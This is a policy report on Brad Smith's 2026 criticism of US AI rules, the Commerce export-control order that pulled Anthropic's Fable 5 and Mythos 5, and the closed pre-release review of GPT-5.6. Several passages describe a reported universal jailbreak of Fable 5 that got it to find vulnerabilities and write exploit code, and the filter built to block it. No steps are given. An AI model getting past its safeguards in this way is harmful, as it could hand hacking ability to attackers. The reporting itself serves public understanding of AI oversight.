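# Microsoft's July 2026 call for transparent US AI rules and its stake in the dispute

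## Brad Smith's July 2026 criticism and the events behind it

On 9 July 2026, *Fortune* published an interview in which Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, criticised how the United States was regulating its most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. He said the country had "regulation without transparent or complete rules". Smith spoke to the reporter Beatrice Nolan on the margins of the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva, an annual conference run by the United Nations' telecommunications agency. *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy* (Nolan, 2026) presented his remarks alongside two events from June. The Commerce Department had used export-control law to force the AI developer Anthropic to take two new models off the market, and two weeks later officials had pressed its rival OpenAI to hold back the public release of another.

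Smith is a lawyer with a degree from Columbia University and further study of international law in Geneva, according to the AI for Good Global Commission's *Commissioner — Brad Smith*. Microsoft trains some AI models itself but also sells a good deal of other companies' AI. Its cloud service Foundry offered Fable 5, one of the two Anthropic models that became unavailable in June. Its programming assistant, GitHub Copilot, offered OpenAI's GPT-5.6 from the day of the model's public launch, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026). Both interventions therefore directly affected the company Smith was speaking for.

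### The models and the interventions

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term has no agreed legal definition; PBS describes "frontier labs" as the companies building the most advanced systems. Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 were all frontier models. They were also all hosted, meaning that they ran on the servers of the developer or a cloud company, and users sent requests and got answers but never received a copy of the model.

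According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same underlying system, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, including automated filters that block requests for help with hacking. A jailbreak gets a model to answer requests that its safeguards should refuse. Some jailbreaks unlock a single behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 could in principle have given anyone much of Mythos 5's hacking ability, so a report of a jailbreak could alarm officials whose main concern was cyberattacks.

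Export controls are US rules that require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign persons. They also apply inside the United States, where showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as an export to that colleague's home country.

- 2 June: President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (the June executive order), which set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release.
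- 9 June: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners.
- 11 June: Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak of Fable 5, as Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reported. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors.
- 12 June: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter (the June directive) requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality and switched both off for everyone that evening.
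- 26 June: Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5 for a group that Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, put at more than 100 companies and institutions. On the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners only, at the government's request.
- 30 June: Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models. Fable 5 came back the next day.
- 7 July: OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would go public that Thursday. By then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, had examined it further, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).
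- 9 July: GPT-5.6 went on general release, and *Fortune* published the interview.

The US government had already dropped both restrictions by the time the interview appeared, so Smith was criticising a method that officials might use again.

### What Smith claimed

Smith supported the intervention against Anthropic. He told Nolan that officials had learned of what they considered a pressing threat to computer security, and that in such a case "I think it's right to act". He defended acting on such a warning but offered no independent evidence that it was sound, and Anthropic disputed it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that several weaker models could also find. In one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model that Anthropic tried could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to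 whom Anthropic showed the Amazon report, called the government's response "way out of line" with its contents, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Someone could agree with her about the report and still agree with Smith, since officials had less than a day between hearing of the problem and issuing the order.

Smith supported Washington's decision to act, but his remark about missing rules was quoted more widely than this endorsement, so he can be mistaken for an opponent of the decision. The Next Web's *the US is regulating AI with rules nobody can read* (2026) reported his support, but described Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, as taking "the other side" by saying he felt good about the block. Nolan, whose interview the article summarised, wrote that Benioff had echoed Smith. On her account, both men thought the government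 had a valid security concern and that Europeans had misread its motives. Microsoft had not always sided with Washington against Anthropic, however. When the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in an earlier dispute over military uses of its models, Microsoft filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, as Il Sole 24 Ore reported.

Nolan also reports Smith as saying that frontier models need assessment before release. Her paraphrase doesn't specify who would do the assessing, whether developers could decline, or whether a bad result would stop a launch, so it could describe either a voluntary test or a full licensing regime. Smith became more specific later in the year, when he called for an emergency brake for AI developers (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*).

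Smith explained what went wrong in June by saying that the government "only had one regulatory tool it could use: an export control tool". Lawyers doubted that even this tool was suitable. Charlie Bullock, a research fellow at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the June directive relied on powers that Congress and the agencies had never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, especially hosted ones. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. Officials could also ask developers to cooperate voluntarily. They asked Anthropic first, which refused, and OpenAI two weeks later, which complied. Smith's claim therefore makes most sense if he meant that export control was the only way to compel a developer that had refused.

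Smith's claim about the purpose of the June directive was more contentious. He said officials wanted to keep the model from everyone, whereas foreign politicians had read the directive as an attempt to cut off foreign users. According to Smith, "They asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market," and officials turned to export controls when the company refused. The sequence of events mostly supports this account. An administration official told Axios that colleagues had spent hours on 12 June trying to get Anthropic to pull the model, and a source at the company described a 1 p.m. call that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave a similar account on social media, reported by Fortune (2026). He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the administration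 then "reluctantly" imposed the controls.

The text of the order is harder to reconcile with this. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order barred foreign nationals and that the shutdown for everybody else was its "net effect". Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Concern about foreign access also predated the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, write that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. By then, Anthropic had given more organisations access to an earlier Mythos model, including a South Korean telecommunications company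 that officials suspected of ties to China.

Smith's account therefore fits Fable 5, a product for the general public, better than it fits Mythos 5, where the argument had been about foreign recipients for weeks. Even for Mythos 5, nationality may have mattered less than trust. When Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June, he cleared a list of named organisations and "their foreign national employees", according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

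"Without rules, businesses can't plan," Smith said, and the June events are a good example. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times that it planned to launch Fable 5 on 9 June, and that nobody had objected. The model became unavailable three days after launch. Microsoft, which resold it through Foundry, had even less warning because the government wrote only to Anthropic, and Foundry customers lost access along with everyone else. OpenAI then went through a different process and was unhappy with it. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that such government access arrangements should not become the long-term default and that the company wants "a repeatable process for future model releases".

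Smith extended the point to customers abroad, who he thinks will not buy American services without confidence in "certainty of supply, continuity of supply". This is slightly at odds with his support for the order. Even if officials did mean to remove Fable 5 from everyone, foreign hospitals and banks that relied on it still lost it, and knowing that Americans lost it too would do little to reassure them. Clear rules would partly solve this problem by letting buyers find out in advance what might trigger a withdrawal and how long one might last.

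### Rules that are not transparent and rules that are not complete

Smith did not define his two adjectives, which describe different faults. Rules lack transparency when officials apply criteria they have not published. Rules are incomplete when officials lack the legal power or the procedure to do what they think necessary. A government could publish a clear safety standard but have no means of enforcing it, or it could have statutory power to block releases but use a secret test to decide which ones. An agency can usually publish its criteria whenever it likes, but Congress would normally have to grant a new power to stop a release.

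The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has both faults by design. It directs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the NSA then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials may share results with developers "as appropriate", but the public will not see the test. The order also provides that its review scheme does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance. Developers may therefore decline to take part, and may still release a model that passes the threshold. Trump had wanted a light touch. PBS reported that he cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier version of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

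Some of what Smith found missing was still being developed. The agencies had 60 days to produce the test and the voluntary framework. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* puts the deadline at 1 August, more than three weeks after the interview. In the meantime, companies had to rely on hints. Nolan noted that the government had not disclosed how it chose "trusted partners", the organisations allowed to use a restricted model before the public, or which models it would vet next. The nearest thing to a published threshold came in June, when an unnamed administration official told Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration.

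The handling of GPT-5.6 could fall under either fault, depending on whose account is right. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, relaying a report in *The Information*, said the administration approved OpenAI's early customers case by case, on criteria that remained unclear. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. If the first account is correct, officials were applying an unpublished standard, and publishing it would address much of Smith's criticism. If the White House is correct, there was no standard to publish, and OpenAI delayed general release for thirteen days because officials asked it to, though they had no power to require it.

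## How an export-control order took Anthropic's models off the market

The June directive was a letter to Anthropic alone, which received it at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June and had both models offline by about 10 p.m. Commerce had used the law on exports of goods, software and technical knowledge to restrict a service whose underlying software never left its developer's servers. No court has decided whether the law reaches that far. If it does not, the government may have had no legal power to stop a release it thought dangerous, and the rules were even less complete than Smith suggested.

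### How Amazon's report reached the government

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak its researchers had found, according to Herrera and Nolan. Officials learned of it on 11 June, when Andy Jassy brought it up on a call with the White House about something else, two sources familiar with Amazon said. Officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent at the Treasury, which he did the same day. He added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including those of Anthropic's rivals.

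Anthropic confirmed on 30 June that the directive came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, but Jassy's personal part in delivering that report is known only from anonymous accounts. *The Information* first reported his calls, as GeekWire noted, and *The Wall Street Journal* followed, both relying on unnamed sources. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss those conversations. At a House hearing in July, a member of Congress asked about Jassy's role. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, declined to confirm or deny the story, S&P Global (2026) reported. At least five other companies also called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, which did not name them.

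Officials say they did more than take Amazon's word. In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a Politico report, a White House official says the NSA looked at the findings and colleagues felt they had "proof". Kessler told the House hearing that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and he said CAISI makes such assessments. It is unclear how much of this checking came before the order. A US official told Axios the government ran its own tests once it saw that the issue needed attention, which could mean before the letter or during the weeks of talks after it.

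### The request and the refusal

Senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. Bessent, Lutnick, Kessler and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, took part. David Sacks reported a blunt refusal, but the officials who spoke to Politico said that Amodei asked for more time and information without committing to withdraw Fable 5. They said Bessent told him that he was making a "bad decision". A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company received no details of the threat on the 1 p.m. call that set the 90-minute deadline.

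These accounts are compatible. An official who thinks a cyber weapon is on public sale will treat a request for more time as a refusal. But Anthropic said that by that evening the government had given it only a verbal description of the problem, which gives a chief executive little basis for recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

The two sides also disagree about whether the government had cleared the launch. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official complains that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released Fable 5 anyway, while Anthropic says it had explicit approval to deploy. Anthropic's side had earlier claimed only that officials had heard of the launch date and not objected. A written approval procedure would have left a record of whether officials approved the launch or just didn't object.

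### What the letter required

Lutnick ordered Anthropic to apply for "an individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models. The requirement covered every destination and any "foreign person", wherever that person was. It applied until further notice, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. He cited rules about foreign military intelligence but gave no facts showing why these two models fell under them.

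The regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including organisations incorporated abroad. An engineer in Ohio on a temporary work visa is therefore a foreign person, so Anthropic could not comply just by blocking foreign internet addresses. It would also have had to establish the immigration status of each user inside the United States, and the order gave it no time to build a system for that. Even one answer to a foreign person might have been an offence, so the only safe course was to switch both models off. The order also barred Anthropic's own foreign staff from using the models, which many of them needed for their work.

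### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives Commerce authority over "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. Ordinarily, a company can check a public list of control categories to work out whether a product needs a licence. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had not been subject to any such restriction.

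BIS can impose a licence requirement without relying on the list by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once. The letters are meant to be fast, and because the regulations already give BIS this power, it need not publish a draft rule and wait for comments each time. Kessler told Congress that the letters also do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Commerce has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often as a first step towards public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The Anthropic letter was new in that it covered every foreigner in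 the world.

Lutnick relied on two provisions, as Mayer Brown explains. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Within a week, four House members from both parties questioned the use of the second provision. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the next paragraph of the statute requires for identifying such technologies and, if not, what authority it had to skip that process. If the process was mandatory and Commerce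 skipped it, the order would have to rest on the military-intelligence rule alone.

The bar on foreigners inside the United States depends on the deemed export rule, which treats any release of "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For the order to work, letting a foreign engineer type questions into Fable 5 would have to count as releasing Fable 5 to the engineer.

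### Whether a model is controlled technology

Export law covers commodities, software and technology. The 2018 act defines technology narrowly, as information necessary for the development, production or use of some other item. A model therefore counts as technology only if someone needs it to make or use something else that the law controls. Mayer Brown's lawyers note that Lutnick did not identify any such item. They also write that, if the model itself was the controlled item, Commerce had never before treated a model that way, separately from its source code or its weights (the numerical parameters that training produces).

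Commerce could have tried to list the models publicly instead. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it. For that reason, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers listing unlikely. Mayer Brown is more optimistic and points to a holding category, 0Y521, in which BIS could publish the technical parameters that concern it. Developers would then at least know which models were affected.

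A listing would still have left most users unaffected. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that model weights are the clearest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself, but that customers of a hosted model never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect the foreign employees who work with them, including some of the researchers Anthropic might need to repair the safeguards.

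Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, based on the model's answers. The regulations already control some equipment and software for carrying out cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gives a foreign user information necessary to develop or use such software, that answer may itself be controlled technology, and the user has plainly received it. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that Lutnick restricted the models, not their answers, and that he named no controlled items that the answers might relate to. The theory could support an order against certain dangerous outputs, but it is much harder to use it to justify barring a foreign student from getting help with an essay.

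### Whether using a hosted model is an export

BIS's own past statements are the government's biggest difficulty. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software over the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, Mayer Brown notes, and BIS still has them on its website. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that a release has to reveal the technology. Seeing an item briefly is not necessarily enough, and neither is "theoretical or potential access" to it. Someone who uses Fable 5 learns nothing directly about the model's weights, architecture or code.

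Congress appears to have understood the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend BIS's authority to cover foreign remote access to controlled American technology. Both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown read the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this authority. The bill is weaker evidence than the bureau's own opinions, because only one chamber had passed it and legislators sometimes write a power into law just to remove doubt.

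The government's strongest reply concerns distillation, in which a developer asks someone else's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has warned repeatedly that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted its models' capabilities this way. If that works, access to a hosted model is a slow way to acquire the technology behind it, and the distinction between using the technology and receiving it becomes less clear. Officials may have had this concern in June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) relays a *Semafor* report that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic's spokesperson said that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

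Against this, the *Harvard Law Review* essay draws a comparison with object code, the form of a program that a computer executes and that people can barely read. A determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, but the regulations leave object code out of the definition of a deemed export. The mere possibility of laborious extraction therefore does not make something a release. The comparison is good for ordinary users but less convincing for a laboratory that sends millions of queries, because extraction has already happened that way if Anthropic's warnings are right. That would be a reason to restrict bulk use or particular customers, but Lutnick's order covered every foreign user from the first question.

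There is also a broader case for the order. The export attorney Dilyn Loveless writes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they are meant to govern. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that this doesn't settle the matter, because with a hosted model the technology stays in the country and only access to its capabilities crosses the border. Loveless's argument is persuasive about the purpose of export law, but the legal dispute is about whether Congress and BIS had yet written that purpose into the rules.

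### Whether a rule about foreign spies can cover all foreigners

Even if a model counts as technology and using it counts as an export, Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence services in a limited set of countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing their use by such services. But it calls extending the rule to every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, "without precedent".

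A defender of the order could answer that foreign spies would hide their identities. Anthropic could not tell a Russian user from a Canadian one, so an order limited to Russians and Chinese might have led to the same shutdown. This is a fair practical point, although Anthropic was already blocking access from inside China. It also makes the whole case for the order depend on how well Fable 5's safeguards worked, which the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein writes that Commerce would have to defend a blanket ban as a precaution against guardrails that did not work.

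Anthropic might have had other defences. The regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated, which is a plausible defence for the company, according to the *Harvard Law Review* essay. This argument fits poorly with the claim that users never receive the software, though lawyers often plead both. Charlie Bullock of LawAI also raised the First Amendment, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech, and concluded that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

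Rozenshtein was more favourable to the government than Bullock, calling the legal framework "facially plausible". But he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security also had to guess, and assumed that Commerce had used a power concerning weapons of mass destruction. The *Harvard Law Review* essay and Mayer Brown's analysis, both written with access to the letter's text, raise more doubts about the legal framework.

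Under the published rules, the government had the weaker argument, especially on remote access, but a judge might still not have restored Fable 5 during a declared security emergency. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* points out that courts tend to give the government leeway on national security questions, and that Amodei himself had just called for a power to block dangerous models. Some lawyers had predicted a quick defeat for the Pentagon's earlier blacklisting of Anthropic, but it was still in force.

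### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

One customer, the American litigation technology company Legion LegalTech, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and employed people in Canada. It asked the court to vacate the directive and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported.

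Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that Fable 5 and its output are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the president's emergency sanctions powers. The case would have tested most of the questions above.

Legion dropped the suit once Anthropic's models came back, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had always been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court decided that question, so companies still don't know the answer and Commerce could use the same theory again.

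### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day. The talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. Press accounts suggested that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, a standard that many security experts think no current model can meet. Baran (2026) reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers had publicly objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work.

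In later, more technical discussions, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown went line by line with government specialists through how the models behave under stress, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). A US official said that CAISI and the NSA rejected the company's first changes as not good enough. Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often.

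It is unclear how much safer this made Fable 5. Anthropic says the technique had only ever unlocked routine defensive work. It also says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did agree, the government's own testers thought well of the protections in place when the government forced the model off the market. The official's account of rejected fixes suggests otherwise, and the two accounts are hard to reconcile without the test results.

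Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he wrote to Brown that "appropriate safeguards" now allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The permission also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Other organisations still needed a licence, Fable 5 remained under the original order, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list of partners "at any time", as Axios reported from the letter.

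The full withdrawal on 30 June, 18 days after the order, rested on three undertakings by Anthropic, set out in Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also announced it would give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and would assign staff and computing power to government testing.

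The undertaking on future models goes well beyond the original problem. Commerce had restricted two products because of one report about one of them, and it gained a say in how Anthropic releases later models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by Legion's lawyers, calls the outcome a truce, which seems right. The two sides had also reached it in private. Five senators complained about this in an August letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) and asked what notice an affected company should get, what evidence it could offer and how it could appeal.

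### Was export control the only tool?

Smith's claim that the government had only one tool is close to right if he meant tools that could compel a company. The June executive order had just ruled out mandatory licensing, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) noted. The Pentagon's blacklisting kept Anthropic's models out of military work but did not affect the general public. The Treasury already uses sanctions law to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but according to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, that law is an even shakier basis than export control, partly because informational materials are exempt and partly because the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

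Smith's account leaves out that the government's shortage of tools was partly a policy choice. The administration had given up the one rule that listed model weights and chosen a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models. Just Security argued in June that Commerce might have no option except private, one-off directives unless the government was willing to consider broader safety regulation. That argument supports Smith's demand for better rules.

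Export controls also gave Lutnick other options. He could have limited the letter to Mythos 5 or to particular customers, or followed it with a public listing that applied to every developer. He chose the fastest and broadest version. Kessler seems content with using export controls, and told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route. Legion's withdrawal left open whether those tools would survive in court.

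### Was the aim to remove the model for everyone?

The best evidence for Smith's other claim is an Axios report published six days before his interview. Axios reported that Amodei telephoned Lutnick on the night of 12 June after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The account relies heavily on an unnamed US official, who had some interest in presenting the shutdown as intended, but it matches officials' demand earlier that day for a complete withdrawal rather than a block on foreigners.

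For Fable 5, then, Smith was probably right about the motive, but this makes the order harder to defend in law. Export controls give Commerce power over what reaches foreigners, and none of the provisions Lutnick cited lets him take a product away from Americans. If he wanted to do that, he did it by imposing a nationality condition that he had reason to think Anthropic could not meet. An order aimed at foreign access would have fitted the statute better, and the foreign politicians whom Smith corrected would then have been right about it.

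## The voluntary review of new models and its unpublished criteria

Besides export control, the administration turned to a voluntary review of new models, which Trump had ordered agencies to set up ten days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. In late June, officials persuaded OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 under a similar voluntary arrangement, although the rules were not yet finished. The White House says it completed them by 1 August, but it has shown them only to the companies it invited.

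### What the executive order provides

Section 3 of the June executive order, as published by the White House, assigns the main work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks. They first had to build the classified test for "covered frontier models". The test measures only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

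Their other task was to design a framework for cooperating with developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model still in development is covered and, if it is, give officials access to it for up to 30 days on terms that protect the developer's trade secrets. Officials and the developer can also choose trusted partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of operators of such infrastructure.

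The president's order does not stop agencies from requiring licences under other laws. Its licensing clause provides only that "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or clearance, and Section 5 expressly preserves powers that agencies hold under other laws. Lutnick could therefore impose a licence requirement on Anthropic without contradicting the order. A White House official, arguing that OpenAI had needed no permission for GPT-5.6, nevertheless cited the order to Axios as a bar on mandatory licensing.

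Section 5 also provides that the order creates no enforceable rights against the government. A developer could not sue under the order if it thought the NSA had misjudged its model or that officials had kept the model for 40 days.

### Thirty days before what?

The signed order refers to access for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", with public release coming later. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, also places the period before release to trusted partners. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) instead places it before public release. So does the White House's own fact sheet, according to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

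The difference could matter greatly to a company planning a launch, because the order does not limit how long the partners may have a model to themselves. A developer could give officials a model on 1 March, pass it to partners on 31 March and still be waiting to sell it in June, without anyone having exceeded the 30 days. The order also doesn't specify what happens if a developer skips the partner stage and releases a model directly to the public, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

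The length of the period was a compromise. The draft that Trump rejected in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

### How officials held back GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, made the request to OpenAI. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. According to TechSpot, officials believed a staggered release would let US intelligence agencies look for threats before criminals and hostile governments had access.

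None of these accounts mentions a legal power behind the request, and the framework that might have governed it was still more than a month away. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. Commerce had just taken Anthropic's models off the market, and Lutnick was involved in this case too. He discussed GPT-5.6 with Altman on 24 June. According to Axios's paraphrase of its source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had "tested and approved" the model.

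OpenAI agreed to start with 20 partners, and Amazon's cloud platform Bedrock was one way for them to get the model, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Quartz (2026). The company's public statement, reproduced in MLex's *OpenAI announces 'limited preview' of GPT-5.6 at White House's request* (2026), described partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI gave officials a list. But Altman had told his staff that officials were approving each customer. OpenAI executives said they could not share details of how the White House did this, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

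OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer officials' questions while CAISI did the further testing that ended the limit. Altman released the model generally a couple of weeks after the preview, as he had hoped. If Lutnick was waiting for every relevant agency to approve, the White House's claim that companies alone decide when to release their models does not describe what happened well, though it is probably right legally.

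Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI was better off in practice. It had been discussing the model with officials since before the June directive and learned what they wanted before launch, so no customer lost a service already in use. Anthropic had a few hours' notice of a binding order against a product already on sale. Neither company could consult a published standard for what would satisfy the government.

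Anthropic did have one advantage over OpenAI, because its order was a legal act with stated grounds. Anthropic could have challenged it in court, and one of its customers did. OpenAI would have struggled to find anything to challenge, because the White House's position was that no decision had been made. Anthropic could also apply for a licence, at least in principle, while OpenAI could only keep answering officials' questions until they had no more.

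### A finished framework that the public cannot read

On 3 August the White House announced that the voluntary framework had been ready by the deadline. Officials would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Many people had expected to read the framework because the order classifies only the cyber test. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

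The next day officials briefed a larger group of companies on the document. The group included Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Microsoft had therefore been briefed on the rules less than four weeks after Smith complained about opaque rules, while its customers and most of its smaller competitors had not. Companies that were not invited still did not know what the document said, Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

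All that is known of the framework's contents comes from people at the briefing, who told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define either criterion. During the 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge.

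The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The executive order refers simply to "AI models" and makes no such exception. The omission is strange for a review concerned with hacking, because a developer can switch off a hosted model, as Anthropic did, but cannot recall one that people have already downloaded.

Officials did not let the companies at the briefing scan or photograph the document, so a month later they were largely working from memory, Axios reported in September. Its sources still did not know how to tell whether a model was covered, and one summed up the definition as the government telling industry, "you know what I mean". The sources also did not know how to start a review or who would examine a model.

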